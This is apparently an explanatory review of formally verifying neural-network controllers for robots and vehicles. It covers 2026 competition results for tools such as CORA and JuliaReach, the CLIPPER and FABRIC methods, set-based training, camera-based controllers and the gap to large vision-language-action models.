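| Task | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Steering a simple car to a goal | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
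| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Airplane | 12 | violation found | violation found | violation found |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 227, smaller start set | unknown | no result |

The quadrotor has to climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within five seconds and stay there. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Its position and velocity can initially differ from zero by up to 0.4 in each direction, but it starts level and not rotating, so only six of its 12 state variables vary initially. The model has no wind or obstacles.

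CORA proved the requirement in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when each of the six ranges was 100 times narrower, which leaves a trillionth of the original set. Simulations suggested that the controller met the requirement on the full set, but JuliaReach's bounds were not tight enough to prove it.

The quadrotor is the only system with 12 state variables that any tool proved safe. The airplane also has 12, and its controller has the most inputs and outputs in the competition, but the airplane violates its safety requirement. JuliaReach took two seconds to find a failing run, which it did by starting every variable at its highest allowed value. In that run, the airplane left its permitted corridor within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds.

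Spacecraft docking remained unsolved although it has only four state variables and linear equations of motion. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this rule, the competition's only nonlinear requirement. The thin margin between the starting speed and the limit probably contributes. At the nearest and fastest start, the spacecraft is 99 metres away and moves at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit is 0.403. Even a small overestimate of its speed makes the computed set cross the limit. When JuliaReach halved the range of starting velocities, which raises the margin to about 0.2 metres per second, it proved the requirement in seven seconds.

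Some of the other proofs cover less than their benchmark describes. In the aircraft collision-avoidance task, the pilot can respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations, so there can be up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences over the ten steps. The tools checked only fixed rules for choosing the acceleration. Two of the four starting climb rates were safe if the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, but only one was safe if the pilot always chose the one that brought the aircraft closer together. Even the second rule does not cover every sequence, because an acceleration that keeps the aircraft farther apart now may lead to a worse advisory later.

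The verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the same 12 benchmarks and a fifth tool, NNV, which did not take part in 2026. The main change was speed. JuliaReach needed 14 minutes instead of 40 for the double pendulum after its developers rewrote its libraries for Taylor models. The competition measures only the tools that enter it, so research may have advanced in ways these verdicts don't reflect.

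### Splitting the motion and the network together

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in *Closing the Loop* in September 2026, applies the splitting methods that work well for isolated networks to the whole closed loop. It represents all the time steps as one large graph containing both the network's neurons and the equations of motion.

To use fast linear bounds throughout, the program has to put straight lines or flat planes above and below the curved parts of the motion. Suppose the air drag on a car is v², with the speed v between 0 and 2. The program evaluates the curve at 0, 1 and 2 and joins the points with straight lines. The joined line is an upper bound that exceeds the curve by at most 0.25, so lowering it by 0.25 gives a lower bound. The program then encloses both bounds between two parallel lines, which are 2v and 2v − 1.25 if the slope is 2.

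If the gap of 1.25 is too wide, the program splits the range at v = 1. The two halves use slopes of 1 and 3, which reduces the gap to 0.25 in each. The program can split a range at any time step, or it can split on a neuron. It estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound and picks the one with the largest estimate. After a split in the middle of a run, it recomputes the later bounds separately for each part.

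In two tests with a fixed number of splits, this freedom made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starts did, but the computation took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with other tools on 12 tasks from the 2025 competition. The table shows times in seconds for the six tasks on which CLIPPER proved the requirement. OvertPoly is an earlier tool that turns the motion and the network into an optimisation problem with 0-or-1 variables.

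| Task | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 0.5 | 60.4 | 12 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 0.7 | 2.0 | 562 |
| Steering a simple car to a goal | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941 |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 3.5 | inconclusive | not supported |
| Navigation, standard controller | 865.1 | 265.1 | not supported |
| Navigation, robust controller | 105.5 | 7.4 | not supported |

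Akinwande and colleagues count ten tasks solved by CLIPPER and eight by CORA. But in four of CLIPPER's ten, the requirement does not hold, and "solved" means only that the tool computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved the requirement in six tasks and CORA in five. CLIPPER's clearest advantage is over tools like OvertPoly. CORA is faster at steering and navigation, probably because CLIPPER stores each set as an upright box, which makes it prone to the wrapping effect when the robot turns.

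CLIPPER did not solve the quadrotor or the docking task. It also works in discrete time, so its proofs don't cover the motion between steps, and its run times can't be compared with those from the 2026 competition. CORA, for example, proved the quadrotor's requirement in the competition but not in this discrete-time comparison.

### Meeting in the middle

A proof can also combine a forward calculation from the start of a run with a backward calculation from a collision. For the original cart, which cannot reverse, the forward calculation gives distances of 0.95 to 1.43 metres from the wall after three seconds. The backward calculation shows that only a cart at 0.9 metres or less can hit the wall within nine seconds. The two sets do not overlap, so no run collides in the first 12 seconds, and the program does not need to compute the forward sets for the last nine.

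FABRIC, which Akinwande and colleagues published in March 2026, combines forward and backward analysis for neural network controllers with nonlinear motion. Like other backward analyses, it over-approximates the backward set for unsafe states and under-approximates it for a goal. A goal proof succeeds if the forward set lies entirely inside the backward set.

Backward steps take a lot of computation because the program starts without an estimate of which states could lead to the target. It therefore begins with the whole region in which the robot operates, bounds the network and the motion there, and computes a box around all the states that could lead to the target. It then repeats the calculation within this smaller box, where the bounds are tighter, until the box hardly shrinks. For the rotating aircraft, this gave a box nearly 3,000 times smaller than an earlier tool's, in less time.

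Even so, most of the steps in FABRIC's tests run forwards. In the car-steering task, it used 47 forward steps and three backward steps. With the largest controller, FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove that the car reaches its goal and 409 to prove safety, or 794 in total. Forward analysis alone checks both properties in a single run, which took 2,928 seconds, so FABRIC was 3.7 times as fast. With the two smaller controllers, it was about 2.2 times as fast.

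FABRIC isn't always faster than forward analysis. On the easier task of the cart with a rotating weight, forward analysis takes two or three seconds, and FABRIC took several times longer. For the rotating aircraft, the safety proof was about 1.7 times faster, but the two proofs together took up to twice as long as one forward run. None of the test systems has more than six state variables.

### One proof for each part of a task

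A car driving around a building may take hundreds of turns, but only of a few kinds. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) used this to remove the limit on the length of a run that can be verified. They trained controllers for a simulated small-scale racing car that senses walls with a laser scanner. Its tracks consist of five kinds of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right.

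Each kind of segment has its own neural network, an entry region and an exit region. The proof has two parts:

- From any state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region without hitting a wall, within a limited number of steps.
- Every state in an exit region leads safely into the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

By induction, the car then completes any sequence of these segments. A track with 20 segments has up to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, layouts, but the proof only has to cover five segment types and 25 transitions between them. Approximation errors also do not accumulate from one segment to the next, because the proof for each segment starts from the whole entry region, however the car got there.

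Another network infers which segment the car is in from the scanner's 1,081 distance readings. It can be wrong, for example when a sharp turn looks like a straight because the corner is still out of range. Ivanov and colleagues therefore verify this network together with all five controllers, including cases where the wrong controller is running.

The result applies only to a simulation model and the five kinds of segment that were checked. A narrower corridor or a track with other cars on it would need a new proof. Manipulation is harder to divide into segments. Picking up a cup consists of reaching, grasping and lifting, but the exit region of the grasp has to include every way the cup might sit in the hand, and the lifting controller has to work for all of them.

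### Training a network that is easier to check

Two networks that behave identically can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Suppose someone adds two neurons to the cart's network that both compute ReLU(d − 2.5). The network multiplies one output by 100 and the other by −100 and adds both to the speed, so they always cancel. For starts between 2 and 3 metres, the speed still lies between 0.5 and 1 metre per second. But interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as unrelated and gives a range from −49.5 to 51 metres per second.

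Training can discourage such hidden cancellations. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights using individual states. Set-based training instead computes bounds on the network's output for a small set of states around each one and adjusts the weights using the whole set. The network then learns to do its task while keeping the bounds tight. Shen and Chou's penalty on large reachable sets has a similar purpose.

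The competition's navigation task tests the effect directly. A robot has to drive around an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. The task comes with two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but only one had set-based training.

| Tool | Standard controller | Robustly trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 parts | 22 s, 25 parts |
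| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 s |

The change in training made CORA's proof about 180 times faster without changing the size of the network. This is a larger gain than most new algorithms in this section achieved, and the change combines well with them. But the engineer has to retrain the controller, which may be expensive or impossible for a large model from another company.

A network that is easy to check may still be unsafe. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found that the competition's "more robust" controller for the double pendulum violates its requirement.

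### Controllers that see through a camera

A proof about a controller that uses images has to cover every image the camera might produce. The usual method for verifying a network on its own allows each pixel to change by a small amount. This works poorly for a robot, because a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel a lot.

If a verification program allows large changes in every pixel, it has to cover countless images that no camera could produce. Suppose the edge of a white object moves from one pixel into the next. When it has moved a distance s, between 0 and 1, the first pixel has brightness 1 − s and the second has brightness s. A neuron that adds the two always gets 1, but if the program lets the pixels vary independently, it has to allow any sum from 0 to 2. With thousands of pixels, such errors make the bounds useless.

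Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, therefore express every pixel in terms of the robot's state. They divide the scene into objects, such as a cart, a pole and the background. As the state changes, each object shifts or rotates in the image in a known way. An existing tool computes two linear functions of this shift or rotation that enclose the brightness of each pixel. The program then combines the objects, layer by layer:

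$$\text{pixel} = m\cdot\text{object} + (1-m)\cdot\text{background},$$

where m is 1 if the object covers the pixel, 0 if it does not, and in between at its edge. The result is a pair of linear bounds for each of the 30,000 numbers in the image, all in terms of a few positions and angles. The program passes these bounds through the controller and the equations of motion to get the next set of states.

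Estornell and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks: a pendulum, a cart with a pole, and a two-link arm. The controllers were fully connected six-layer networks. For images of 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the image for one time step took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for the arm. For images with a hundredth of the pixels, it took between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds, so the time grew more slowly than the number of pixels.

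The computed sets remained useful for several time steps but grew looser, especially for the second link of the arm. They were also looser for larger images. Each image size needs its own trained controller, so Estornell and colleagues cannot tell whether larger images are harder to bound or their controllers behave less predictably.

These proofs cover the images that a simple simulator draws, but not glare, a dirty lens or an object missing from the scene description. The method also needs the equations of motion and a scene that divides neatly into objects. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would require a further guarantee that the simulation matches reality.

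For scenes that are too complicated to describe by hand, other researchers train a network to generate camera images from the robot's state. They place it in front of the controller and verify the two as one larger network with few inputs. The proof covers every image the generator can produce for the given states. A real camera may produce others, and it is hard to know how many because the generator learned from examples. Lin and colleagues avoid images in their runway proof by assuming a bound on the error of the position estimate, but that bound still needs to be justified.

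### The gap to vision-language-action models

OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters. The quadrotor's controller in the competition has about 9,300 if it takes all 12 state variables as inputs, so OpenVLA is roughly 750,000 times as large. Even if CORA's running time of 33 seconds grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, a proof covering the same five seconds of flight would take more than nine months. OpenVLA's input is a 224-by-224-pixel image, or about 150,000 numbers, and a written instruction.

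The size of the network is only part of the problem. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the method CROWN-Reach uses to bound networks can scale to very large ones on graphics processors. But a closed-loop proof for a robot that tidies a kitchen would also need equations for how cups, cloths and drawers move when the robot touches them, and a model of everything its camera might see. It would also need a specification more precise than "Put the cup on the shelf", which leaves out how full the cup may be and what else may fall off the shelf.

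Many properties people would like to prove are also false. In the tests by Kanwal and colleagues, Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 failed to pick up the object in more than a third of randomly drawn scenes, so no verifier, however fast, can prove that it always succeeds. Until the controller improves, searching for failing runs is more useful, as with the airplane in the competition.

Narrower properties can be easy to prove even for a very large model. If the last step of the software limits every joint's commanded speed to 0.25 radians per second, no command exceeds that speed, whatever a 7-billion-parameter model outputs. This proof covers only the limiter, so it does not show that the arm moves in the right direction or avoids a person standing next to it.

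A shield extends the same idea from a fixed limit to a check that depends on where people and objects are. Thumm and Althoff's shield would give the same guarantee if a vision-language-action model supplied its targets, but it would not guarantee that the model had understood the instruction.
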